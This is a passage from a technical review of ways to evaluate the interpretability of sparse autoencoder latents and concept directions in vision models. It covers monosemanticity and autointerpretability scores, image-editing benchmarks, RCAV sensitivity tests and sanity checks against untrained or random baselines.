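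Filus and Pokuciński propose a score with no judge model, the Tversky monosemanticity score. They describe each image by the set of latents that fire on it above their own average in the training data. For two images with sets *A* and *B*, the similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A* ∩ *B*| + α|*A* \ *B*| + β|*B* \ *A*|).

The two weighted terms count the latents that fire on only one of the images. With α and β both set to 1, as in the paper, the similarity is the IoU of the two sets of active latents. For example, if "wings", "beak" and "feathers" fire on both images, "sky" only on the first and "branch" only on the second, the similarity is 3/5. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

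For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the rank correlation with MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries. Agreement varied more for CLIP, as one would expect if CLIP's geometry distorts MS. However, none of the evaluation's five stages involves human participants.

Removing the judge model also creates new problems, because the score then depends on the rest of the dictionary. A latent that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and awnings is monosemantic, but it would score badly because few other latents would fire on all three. A "winter forest" latent would probably score well even though it merges snow and firs. Duplicate latents raise the score. If the dictionary contained five copies of "wings", the two bird photographs would share 7 of 9 latents instead of 3 of 5. The minimum score depends on sparsity. Two images that share only the latent being scored have a similarity of 1/19 if ten latents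 fire on each, but 1/127 if 64 do.

### What an average similarity hides

Suppose half of a latent's images show police logos and half show dog fur, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. The latent's MS is about 0.45. A latent whose images all have a pairwise similarity of 0.45 gets the same score, although only the first is clearly polysemantic. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) distinguishes the two cases with separate measures of how clear the common theme is and whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. Plotting the pairwise similarities would also show the two groups.

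MS tends to be lower for general concepts, because even a perfect "plant" latent activates on more varied images than a perfect "sunflower" latent. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of species, with groups of latents sized to match levels of the biological classification. The first three latents, which this type of SAE encourages to be general, had an average MS of 0.06, while the last and most specialised group averaged 0.24.

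Sparser SAEs also score higher. In one series, allowing one active latent per image gave an average MS of 0.37 and explained 31% of the variance, while allowing 50 gave 0.07 and explained 75%. With only one active latent, an SAE does little more than sort images into clusters, so the images that activate a given latent naturally look alike. Part of the increase in MS may not reflect better human understanding, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a neuron fires and how well people understand it, though they tested neurons rather than latents.

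*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) dealt with this by comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents and similar reconstruction. It added a penalty on latents that were close to firing but not selected. In a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, trained on a supervised vision transformer, the penalty raised average MS from 0.35 to 0.47. The penalty had been tuned to maximise MS, so this result needed independent support, which came from ImageNet's labels. The average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

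Their results also show that the top images can leave out much of what activates a latent. In a TopK SAE with 128 active latents, trained on CLIP, the average MS was 0.42, but only 10% of the images that activated a typical latent came from its most common class, or 17% when images were weighted by activation strength. Some of those latents may represent concepts that many classes share, such as "striped". To find out, an evaluator has to look at images from the middle and bottom of the activation range, as Jacquier and colleagues do.

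### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced explanation scores for language models in 2023. They used GPT-4 to write an explanation of a neuron and then to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. A later system from the research group EleutherAI uses open models and a simpler task, deciding which passages activate the unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that this reduced the cost about 150-fold.

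Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the autointerpretability score (AIS) to vision. Their main change was to turn images into text:

1. **Train.** They train an SAE on patch embeddings, so that every latent has an activation at each location.
2. **Caption.** They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and the vision-language model LLaVA describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
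3. **Explain.** For each latent, they take the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model from the Gemma family reads the captions of five of them, along with the latent's activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what they have in common.
4. **Simulate.** The same model reads that sentence and the captions of ten other images, the remaining five top images and five random ones, and predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
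5. **Score.** The AIS is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

An explanation can get a good score even if it is too narrow. In one published example, Gemma's explanation for a latent in an SAE trained on bird photographs was "green vegetation", and the AIS was 0.76. But one of the squares given to Gemma, captioned as blue sky with white clouds, had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a patch of grass. The latent may respond to backgrounds in general, in which case "green vegetation" would still predict its activations well as long as most backgrounds in the test images are green.

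A description can also score well without indicating where in an image a latent responds. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 in half the squares of its five top images and 0 everywhere else. A simulator that predicts 5 for every square in the top images and 0 for every square in the random ones gets a correlation of 0.58, because it distinguishes the top images from the random ones. Computing the correlation within each top image would test location separately.

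### How much the human check supports

Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept 16 people's answers. They tested two latents from a Matching Pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five images with the activations marked on them, described the concept, and then predicted activations on ten new images, on a scale of three levels instead of eleven.

For each image, the researchers compared the participants' average AIS with Gemma's. The correlation across 14 images was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.133 to 0.866. This figure excludes the other six images because the latent did not activate in them, so a correlation can't be computed there. The interval ranges from a negligible relationship to a very close one, although the abstract describes the study as validating the approach.

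A bigger problem is that the data points are images, not latents. The result suggests that people and Gemma find the same images difficult, which could happen because a large lake is easier for both than a few twigs. It can't show that people find latents with a higher AIS easier to understand, because it covers only two latents, both with obvious concepts. A study with 100 latents across the range of scores could answer that question. If the correlation were again 0.62, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.73.

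Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both latents (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). This shows that captions can contain enough information for simple concepts. But a model that predicts better than people may rely on things they don't notice, so the result isn't evidence that Gemma's score can replace a measure of human understanding.

The shuffled-caption control is more convincing for what it tests. When the researchers randomly reassigned the captions, the average AIS for 100 latents fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the captions matching their squares and doesn't come from the format of the task. But the control doesn't test whether an explanation is specific to its latent. On a dataset of birds, descriptions such as "feathers" or "branches" may predict many latents moderately well, and the researchers report that most of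 the common terms in Gemma's explanations were generic. Scoring each latent with another latent's explanation would show how well generic descriptions score.

### Do the scores agree with each other?

The main experiment covered three types of SAE, three networks (DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets, for 27 dictionaries of 12,288 latents. Besides AIS and MS, the researchers computed several standard scores. The table averages each over the nine combinations of network and dataset:

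| Score | Standard SAE | TopK | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents active | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Explained variance (*R*²) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average distance from a direction to the nearest activation | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coherence (highest cosine between two directions) | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Connectivity (share of latent pairs that ever fire on the same image) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
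| MS | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| AIS | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Reconstruction was good in every case, but AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so high explained variance does not indicate a high AIS. Chiaburu and colleagues also report that the scores hardly correlate with one another. Only the three pairs formed by the share of active latents, the distance to the nearest activation, and coherence passed their threshold of 0.6. Neither MS nor AIS correlated strongly with any other score, and the correlation between the two is about −0.33, calculated from their published values.

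They conclude, sensibly, that no single score of this kind is enough to verify interpretability. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) similarly found, in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, that automated metrics for explanation methods did not reflect what mattered to people in their experiments. But the new correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because several of the scores barely vary. Connectivity is exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 dictionaries, and explained variance never falls below 0.89. Coherence depends on the two most similar directions out of 12,288, so a single duplicate pair can push it to 1.

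The MS results have a more specific problem because Chiaburu and colleagues use the printed formula, which divides by the number of image pairs, so a latent that fires more often gets a higher score. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the standard SAE has the highest MS, TopK is second and Matching Pursuit is last, the same order as their numbers of active latents. The judge model also changes with the network. SigLIP judges the supervised transformer, DINOv2 judges SigLIP, and the supervised transformer judges DINOv2, so differences in MS between networks could come from the judges.

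The researchers compare their highest MS, 0.106, with Pach and colleagues' scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6, and take the difference as a sign that SAEs trained on patches are less monosemantic than SAEs trained on whole images. The scores aren't comparable if the two groups used different denominators. A different denominator would also explain why the original DINOv2 neurons have a higher MS than the SAE's latents here (0.060 against 0.050), when Pach and colleagues found the reverse.

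Most of these SAEs have unusually many active latents. A TopK SAE with 20% of its latents active uses about 2,458 at a time, more than the 768 dimensions of the largest embeddings, and the standard SAE uses about 6,100. Pach and colleagues typically allowed 20. Only the Matching Pursuit SAE, which uses at most 100, is sparse in the usual sense, and it had the highest average AIS.

All 27 data points are also averages over dictionaries, so these correlations don't show whether the scores agree on individual latents within one dictionary. An evaluator needs to know that to pick out good latents. A better test would be to compute AIS and a correctly normalised MS for a few hundred latents in one sparse dictionary.

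### A bad unit or a bad captioner?

A latent can have an AIS of 0.35 because it is hard to describe or because the captions and the language model lost the information. If the errors are independent, the score is roughly the correlation between the latent and the concept in the explanation, multiplied by the correlation between the concept's true presence and the simulator's prediction of it. A score of 0.35 could come from a first correlation of 1 and a second of 0.35, from the reverse, or from about 0.59 for each.

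In the study, the same SAE had an average AIS of 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model and between 0.33 and 0.35 with most of the larger ones, so a weak language model can lower the score considerably. The levelling off suggests that the remaining loss comes from the captions or the latents, and using a bigger language model won't help determine which. Each square of the grid is 56 pixels wide, and a caption such as "a bird's feathers" leaves out most of what distinguishes one wing from another. Latents for fine textures or small parts could therefore score badly even if people would recognise them immediately.

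An evaluator can measure the loss by scoring artificial units whose concept she knows. For example, she could use pixel labels to compute the share of sky in each square, treat that share as the unit's activation, and run the last four steps as usual. If this perfect sky unit scores 0.5, then 0.35 is a fairly good result for a real latent. The test should include small and unusual concepts, because the captioner probably describes those worst. She could also skip the captions and give the images directly to a vision-language model, as Chiaburu and colleagues suggest for future work.

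### The latents behind the average

Each average AIS in the study covers at most 200 of the 12,288 latents, chosen for having the highest average activation among those that fire often enough. Rare latents, such as one for a time stamp on a few images, would probably be left out. The average also excludes latents whose true and predicted activations are all zero, which removed 36 of the 200 for one dictionary.

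Even within the sample, an average can hide large differences between latents. The TopK SAE trained on the supervised transformer with ImageNet images had an average AIS of only 0.05, although 57% of its latents had a correlation that differed significantly from zero, which for 160 squares means above about 0.16 or below −0.16. With an average this low, many of those correlations must have been negative, so those latents tended to fire where their explanations predicted they wouldn't. The average alone suggests only that the explanations were uninformative, whereas a histogram of the scores would have shown the negative correlations. The most negative latents would be the first to inspect.

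## Changing one attribute or one direction at a time

Scores computed on ordinary photographs can't separate things that always appear together in them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE latents to the object labels of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The four top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one showed no visible ball. The latent may respond to courts, rackets or players, and we can't rule that out by looking at more tennis photographs. Erasing the ball from a photograph would test this, because a latent that depends on the ball should then stop firing.

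An evaluator can change the attribute a unit is named after in the image to test whether the unit's activation follows it. She can also change the activation along one direction to test whether that direction affects the network's output.

### Letting several latents share one attribute

Before editing an image, the evaluator has to know which latents should respond. Klotz and colleagues used COCO's 80 object categories and CUB, a set of bird photographs that annotators labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast". They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on one activation per image from CLIP and DINOv2.

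The simplest rule is to match each attribute to the latent with the highest F1, where a latent fires if its activation is above 0. This fails when an SAE splits an attribute between latents. Suppose annotators labelled ten images "striped breast". One latent fires on images 1 to 5 and another on images 6 to 9, and neither fires on any other image. The rule picks the first latent, which has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If we count an image as detected when either latent fires, the two together detect nine of the ten images, with an F1 of 0.95.

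Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) builds such groups one latent at a time:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled images.
2. Remove the images on which it fires from the list of images still to explain.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images, and count the group as firing whenever any member fires.
4. Stop when a new latent no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

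The recommended measure of a match in steps 1 and 3 is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. Precision matters more because another latent can fill in missed images but can't cancel a false alarm. A latent that fires on all ten striped birds and ten other images has the same F1 as the first latent above, 0.67, but its F0.5 is 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the first latent.

Implementations of the method should follow the paper's algorithm, which joins the latents with a logical OR, rather than its printed formula for the final score, which uses AND. In the example, no image activates both latents, so AND would give an F1 of 0.

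Joining the latents with the best individual scores works badly, because they tend to cover the same images and each adds its own errors. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents on COCO, groups of ten latents chosen this way had a matching score of 0.08 after the correction described next, compared with 0.34 for FBMP.

### Correcting for the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary gets more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues run the same matching on an untrained SAE and subtract its score. Suppose that with 256 latents, a trained SAE scores 0.35 and an untrained one scores 0.10, and that with 4,096 latents they score 0.40 and 0.20. The larger dictionary has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score, 0.20 compared with 0.25 for the smaller one.

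The correction removes the advantage of having more random candidates, but trained latents can still match an attribute for the wrong reason. Most cardinals have red breasts, so a latent that detects cardinals will match "red breast" fairly well, and a large dictionary has room for many latents that each detect one species.

### Making pairs that differ in one attribute

To catch such latents, Klotz and colleagues made two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, the model receives a photograph of a bird and a second photograph that shows the new attribute, such as a spotted breast, with instructions to change that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. Each edit replaces one attribute with another, so every pair tests both an addition and a removal. In synCOCO, the model only removes objects, because adding them could make a picture implausible,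 for example by putting a car in a dining room. It removes the object category with the fewest instances in the scene, or the one covering the largest area if there is a tie.

A classifier trained on the original labels checked every pair and flagged those where its prediction didn't fit the intended change. It was a weak checker, with an F1 of only 0.42 on the synthetic images of either dataset, so people had to do much of the work:

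| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs that people reviewed | the flagged ones | all 2,504 unflagged, 1,488 flagged |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |

In the synCOCO review, people rejected 36% of the pairs that a classifier had accepted, mostly because the edit had left part of the object in place.

In the main review of synCUB, reviewers checked only the flagged pairs. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7%, and the researchers estimate the remaining error at roughly 10%. It may be somewhat higher, because the blind reviewers also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, whereas the main review removed only 8% (130 of about 1,650).

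### Scoring the response to an edit

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched latents react in the right direction. For each pair, let *g* be 1 if any latent in an attribute's group fires on the original image and 0 otherwise, and let *g*′ be the same for the edited image. The response is *g*′ − *g*, which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits added and Δ_rem for those they removed, and

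TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose 100 edits each change a bird's plain breast to a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "plain" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20, and the TAPAScore is 0.55. The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where Δ_add is set to 0. Scores from the two datasets therefore aren't comparable.

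Chance matches between latents and attributes don't inflate this score much, since a latent matched by chance is unlikely to respond when the attribute changes. But the score misses partial responses, because it still counts a latent as firing when its activation falls from 5 to 0.1.

This all-or-nothing counting also gives FBMP an advantage in one of the study's comparisons. Klotz and colleagues compared FBMP with a matching method that uses activation strength, and FBMP had the higher TAPAScore at nearly every dictionary size. But FBMP treats a group as active whenever any latent is above 0, which is the same rule TAPAScore uses.

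### When better matching brings a weaker response

The table describes the results for SAEs trained on CLIP activations, with groups chosen by FBMP and matching scores corrected for dictionary size:

| SAE type | Dataset | Matching as the dictionary grows | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | birds | rises up to 2,048 latents | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | birds | peaks at 512 | follows matching |
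| Matryoshka | birds | peaks at 256 | follows matching |
| JumpReLU | birds | rises from 256 up to 4,096 | roughly level |
| TopK, BatchTopK | COCO | rises, then levels off | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | COCO | rises, then levels off | falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | COCO | level or rising | rises up to 2,048, but low overall |

A large TopK dictionary therefore scores better on labelled photographs but responds worse when the attribute itself changes. Latents for single species could explain this. If a cardinal latent was matched to "red breast", it would not activate when an image editor turns a sparrow's breast red, because the bird is still a sparrow. On COCO, latents for whole scenes could have the same effect, since a tennis-match latent could stay active after the ball is removed.

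Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across SAE types and dictionary sizes. The correlation was positive for every matching rule on synCUB, but on synCOCO it was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. Their introduction reports a positive correlation without mentioning the synCOCO results. An evaluator who chose a dictionary for COCO by its matching score could end up with one of the less responsive ones.

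They recommend moderate dictionary sizes. This advice fits the CLIP results better than the DINOv2 results, where the response declined less as dictionaries grew and Matryoshka SAEs on birds responded best at the largest sizes. Measuring the response at several sizes for the network being tested is safer.

### Changing the activation instead

Edited images test what a unit reads. To find out whether the network uses a direction, an evaluator can skip the image and add the direction to the activation. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, call their version Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). If **v** is the direction and *f*ₖ is the probability that the rest of the network assigns to class *k*, the sensitivity for one image is

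*s*(**x**) = *f*ₖ(**x** + α**v**/‖**v**‖) − *f*ₖ(**x**),

where α is the length of the step. The score for a class is the share of its images for which *s* is zero or positive, minus 0.5. If a step along "snow" raises the wolf probability on 80 of 100 wolf photographs and lowers it on the other 20, the score is 0.30. Doumanoglou and colleagues rescale it to run from −1 to 1, which makes this 0.60.

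Pfau and colleagues stepped along the weights of a linear classifier, which form a decoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues stepped along the encoding direction instead, following the advice of Pahde and colleagues. The choice matters because, in the earlier wolf example, moving along the decoding direction for snow also changed the brightness.

RCAV replaced TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced directions learned by separating concept images from random ones. TCAV uses the gradient of the output, so it describes only the effect of an infinitely small step. Pfau and colleagues compared both methods against real changes to images. They trained a network on lymph-node images in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast, then changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. Given two images, RCAV correctly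 identified the one whose prediction moved more 92% of the time and TCAV 45%, where guessing would give 50%. For textures on pictures of clothing, the figures were 64% and 53%. RCAV's result on contrast is good evidence that a step in activation space can stand in for a real edit, at least for a simple property of the whole image.

### Comparing with random directions

Moving along almost any direction changes the output a little, so a sensitivity score must be compared with the scores of directions that represent nothing. The choice of test greatly affects the result.

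*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the usual test for TCAV. The analyst trains 30 directions for a concept, each with the same concept images but a different set of random images. She then uses a *t*-test to compare their average score with the average for directions trained only on random images. Because the concept directions share the same concept images, their scores can be nearly identical, and a small difference between the averages is then enough to pass the test.

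For example, suppose the 30 concept directions have an average score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 30 random directions average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.003. But if the random scores are roughly Gaussian, more than half of random directions score at least as far from 0.50 as the concept directions' average.

Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the concept images, train a classifier on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times to get random directions. The *p*-value is the share of these directions whose score is at least as far from zero as the concept's.

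They tried both tests on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, such as texture and "great white shark". TCAV found a significant effect every time. RCAV found one in 13% of cases, and in none after correcting for the number of tests. Nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks, so calling these effects false positives is partly a guess. But a test that always finds an effect can't distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones.

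The kind of random direction also matters. Drawing the noise directions uniformly instead of from shuffled labels, while keeping RCAV's score, raised the rate from 13% to 40%. This is probably because uniform directions mostly point where activations hardly vary, which makes the comparison easy.

Unsupervised methods have no concept labels to shuffle, so an evaluator could instead shuffle a unit's readings across patches and put them into the covariance formula for encoding directions. The resulting direction has no link to the concept but still points mainly along directions in which the activations vary.

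### Interpretable directions with less influence

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the influence of all the direction sets they had scored against labels. For each set they averaged the size of the rescaled RCAV score over every direction and every class:

| Network and number of directions | PCA | NMF | Clustering, unconstrained | Clustering, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 448 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
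| EfficientNet, 1,120 | 0.95 | not applicable | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3, 1,792 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, 1,792 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| VGG16, 448 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On ResNet18, ranking the sets by influence exactly reverses their ranking by precision, so the most interpretable sets had the least influence. The researchers suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects many classes, while one that represents a single concept affects only a few.

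That is plausible, and it would make the result less worrying. A "snow" direction should affect the predicted probability of ski slopes, but hardly affect most of the 365 scene types that ResNet18 recognises. Averaging over all classes gives higher scores to directions with broad effects. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a direction that raises a probability by 0.0001 on every image gets the maximum score.

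The other networks don't establish a general rule. Three of them show gaps of at most 0.04, and VGG16 reverses the order.

Scores near 0.95 could also arise because the part of the network after the tested layer is almost linear. Pfau and colleagues point out that if this part is linear, a step in a fixed direction has the same effect on every input, so every direction gets the maximum score. Doumanoglou and colleagues took their activations from the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet18 and EfficientNet is followed only by averaging and one linear layer. The final conversion into probabilities makes the effect depend somewhat on the image when there are many classes, but even meaningless directions can score high.

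The comparison with random directions supports this reading. On EfficientNet, both clustering variants had an average score of 0.94, but only 107 of the unconstrained variant's 1,120 directions had a significant effect on at least one class, compared with 673 for the constrained variant. The constrained variant also had more significant directions on ResNet50 (1,353 of 1,792, compared with 393) and ResNet18 (304 of 448, compared with 264). Evaluators working near the output should report the number of significant directions because it shows differences between the variants that the average score misses.

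The constrained variant has an advantage here because its training moves activations along the encoding directions and adjusts those directions according to how the network's predictions change. Its higher counts show that this training worked, but not that it found concepts the other variant missed.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their discovered directions on ResNet18 with supervised encoding directions, which are estimated from labels. Their measure of relative influence was 0.34, and they conclude that the supervised directions have less influence because this is below 0.5. But the formula doesn't support that threshold, because it counts a supervised direction as more influential only if it beats every discovered direction with the same label. If all directions were equally influential, this would happen half the time with one competitor and a third of the time with two. The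 407 discovered directions that passed the IoU cut-off shared 269 labels, about 1.5 per label, so equal influence would give roughly 0.4 or more. A result of 0.34 still suggests that the supervised directions have less influence, but the gap may be smaller than the comparison with 0.5 implies.

### Testing whether two directions form a pair

On real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested whether each decoding direction and its estimated encoding direction belong together. They used activation maximisation, which changes an image's pixels step by step to make a unit respond more strongly:

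1. They collect images in which the concept's detector fires.
2. They adjust the pixels to raise the reading at the patches where it fired.
3. They record the activations of those patches after each step and fit a straight line through them.
4. They compare the direction of the line with the estimated encoding direction.

If the pair is right, strengthening the concept in the image should move the activation along the encoding direction. On ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the fitted line. That is far above chance in a space of 512 or more dimensions, though a cosine of 0.7 is still an angle of about 45°. When the researchers estimated the encoding directions from all patches instead of only those with the concept, the agreement was visibly worse, which is consistent with their synthetic experiment.

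A high cosine may arise even when the decoding direction **w** represents nothing. The estimated encoding direction is **w** multiplied by the covariance matrix of the activations. A small step in the pixels moves the activation along **w** multiplied by another matrix, which describes how activations respond to pixel changes. If the two matrices are similar, the directions will agree for almost any **w**. Running the test on random decoding directions, each with its own estimated partner, would show how much of the 90% comes from this similarity alone. Even a real success would show only that the two directions belong together, since a "winter forest" pair would also pass.

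### Removing a planted concept

The strongest intervention in the study used the small chess network that had learned to rely on the stamped word "rook". When every test image carried the stamp, the network classified every piece as a rook, and its accuracy was 34%. The researchers then subtracted the discovered encoding direction from patches where the detector found the stamp, just enough to lower the detector's reading to its average in unstamped patches. Accuracy rose to 65% on stamped images and fell only from 93% to 92% on clean ones.

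They repeated the correction with ten random directions. Nine gave no improvement, and one gave an improvement of 15 percentage points, about half the gain from the original correction. Subtracting the decoding direction also gave no improvement, so the direction that detects the stamp did not help to remove it. This result is easier to interpret than the average influence scores because the researchers knew what the network relied on, measured the size of the effect and used random directions as a control. But they tested only one conspicuous stamp, and a third of the stamped images remained misclassified.

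### How interventions mislead

An edit can change more than the evaluator intended. Klotz and colleagues measured how often an edit switched on or off the latents matched to untouched attributes. The rate was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. They call these rates low, but on synCUB's bird images an edit affected about one in five untouched attributes. Some of these changes are legitimate, because "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for yellow. Some probably come from failed edits or from traces that the editing model leaves on every picture.

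Such traces matter more on synCOCO. If latents tended to switch off after any edit, the effects on additions and removals in synCUB would largely cancel. synCOCO has only removals, so the latents would seem responsive. Having the editing model reproduce each image unchanged would measure this effect, and the latents' response to those copies should be close to zero.

A unit may also fail to respond because the network never represented the attribute. Annotators recorded whether a bird's orange feathers were on its upper or lower side, and a group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired strongly on birds with orange underparts. The SAE may have merged two attributes that CLIP keeps apart, or CLIP may hardly distinguish them. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations and run on the same edited pairs can help determine which happened. If the classifier detects the change and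 the latents don't, the SAE lost the information. Klotz and colleagues report such classifiers as an upper bound.

A changed activation may be one that no image could produce. If the amount of snow in real patches runs from 0 to 4, a step of 10 tests the network on an activation it has never processed. The same step size can also be ordinary for a PCA direction along which activations vary widely but extreme for a concept that is rarely present, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. Pfau and colleagues recommend a step that changes the output probability by 0.001 to 0.1. On the contrast data, steps from 0.1 to 100 all ranked images about equally well, but this result covers only one concept in one network.

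The chess correction used a better rule, which sets the reading to a value that real patches have. If *t* is that value and **w** has a dot product of 1 with the encoding direction **ŝ**, the new activation is

**x**′ = **x** + (*t* − **w** · **x**)**ŝ**.

This keeps the amount of the concept within its normal range, though its combination with the rest of the patch may still be unusual. An evaluator can check this by comparing the distance from **x**′ to the nearest real activation with the usual distance between neighbouring real activations.

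Finally, there may be no single direction to move along. With edited pairs, an evaluator can test this by subtracting the activation before each edit from the activation after it and finding the direction that best fits all the differences. Pfau and colleagues report that one direction captured 37% to 84% of the change for contrast, depending on the layer, and 24% to 44% for clothing textures. They say this is why RCAV did worse on textures, but the explanation is incomplete, since RCAV still ranked 89% of pairs correctly in the layer where one direction captured 37% of the contrast change. Their printed formula also gives the share not captured, which would reverse the comparison, so anyone who repeats the calculation should check which share the code returns.

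## Checking whether a score can be trusted

In Rocchi and colleagues' study, an untrained SAE scored higher than a trained one on containment. Scoring only trained SAEs would not have revealed this. Evaluators can check for such problems by first applying a score to units whose quality they already know.

### Controls with a known answer

| Control | How to make it | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
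| Random activations | give each unit random activations that are non-zero as often as before | any link between the unit and the image |
| Untrained SAE | keep the random starting weights and set the threshold so that the usual number of latents fire | everything that training the SAE adds |
| Untrained network | train the SAE on a network with random weights | everything the network learned |
| Shuffled units | swap the encoding directions among the latents | the pairing of decoding and encoding directions |
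| Oracle (synthetic data only) | use the true directions and the true amounts | nothing |

A usable score ranks the oracle first, good methods next and the degraded controls last, with gaps larger than the score's noise. The controls should fire as often as the trained units, because many scores change with sparsity alone.

If a score gives trained and untrained SAEs the same result on a real network, the score may be insensitive, or the training may have achieved nothing. For example, Klotz and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with 128 and 256 latents on DINOv2 activations for COCO, and these matched the labels barely better than untrained ones. The same score did separate the other SAE types from the untrained baseline, so the problem was probably with these JumpReLU SAEs. If a score separates no SAE from the baseline, the score itself is the most likely problem, but only data with known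 directions can show whether it is.

### Random SAEs on a trained network

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations, using a trained CLIP throughout. They tested their own matching score and TAPAScore, the monosemanticity score (MS), the feature monosemanticity score (FMS) and centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). FMS uses a predictor trained to relate latents to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the original embedding are still neighbours in the SAE's latent space. In a simplified version, a photograph scores 0.7 if seven of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding are still among its ten nearest in the latent space.

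| Score | Untrained SAE compared with trained | Random activations compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | drops to near zero | drops to near zero |
| MS | little change | little change |
| FMS | little change on birds, lower on COCO | little change on birds, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | much higher | lower |

CKNNA probably rises for the untrained SAE because random projections roughly preserve distances. A trained SAE rearranges the images according to the concepts it has learned, which moves some neighbours apart. CKNNA may still usefully measure how much of the embedding's geometry the SAE preserves, but a high value doesn't mean the latents are interpretable. Testing with random activations alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, since they lowered CKNNA as expected.

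If activations are random, the weights in MS are unrelated to how similar the images are, so the expected score is the average similarity of the whole dataset. The trained SAEs also average close to that level, which broad latents could explain. Most SAEs in this study used 32 active latents per image, so in a dictionary of 128, a typical latent fires on a quarter of all images. Latents this broad would have a low MS even if training had improved them.

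Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS was not designed to score a whole SAE, and that they use the average over latents as a stand-in. Their result is a good reason not to compare SAEs by average MS at this level of sparsity. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding that human judgments match MS when two individual units' scores are far apart.

TAPAScore's near-zero result for random activations follows from its definition, because random units fire equally often before and after an edit. The near-zero result is more informative for the untrained SAE, whose latents respond to the image and sometimes match an attribute by chance, but hardly react when the attribute changes.

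The comparison pools four SAE types and six dictionary sizes and uses matching scores without the correction for size. A large untrained dictionary could therefore score close to a small trained one, and this would not be visible in the averages.

### A trained SAE on a random network

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on CT and MRI slices, using embeddings from DINOv3, from BiomedParse (a network trained on biomedical images) and from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each latent, they looked up which organs appear in its ten top images and calculated

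*M* = *C* × (1 − *H*/ln 121).

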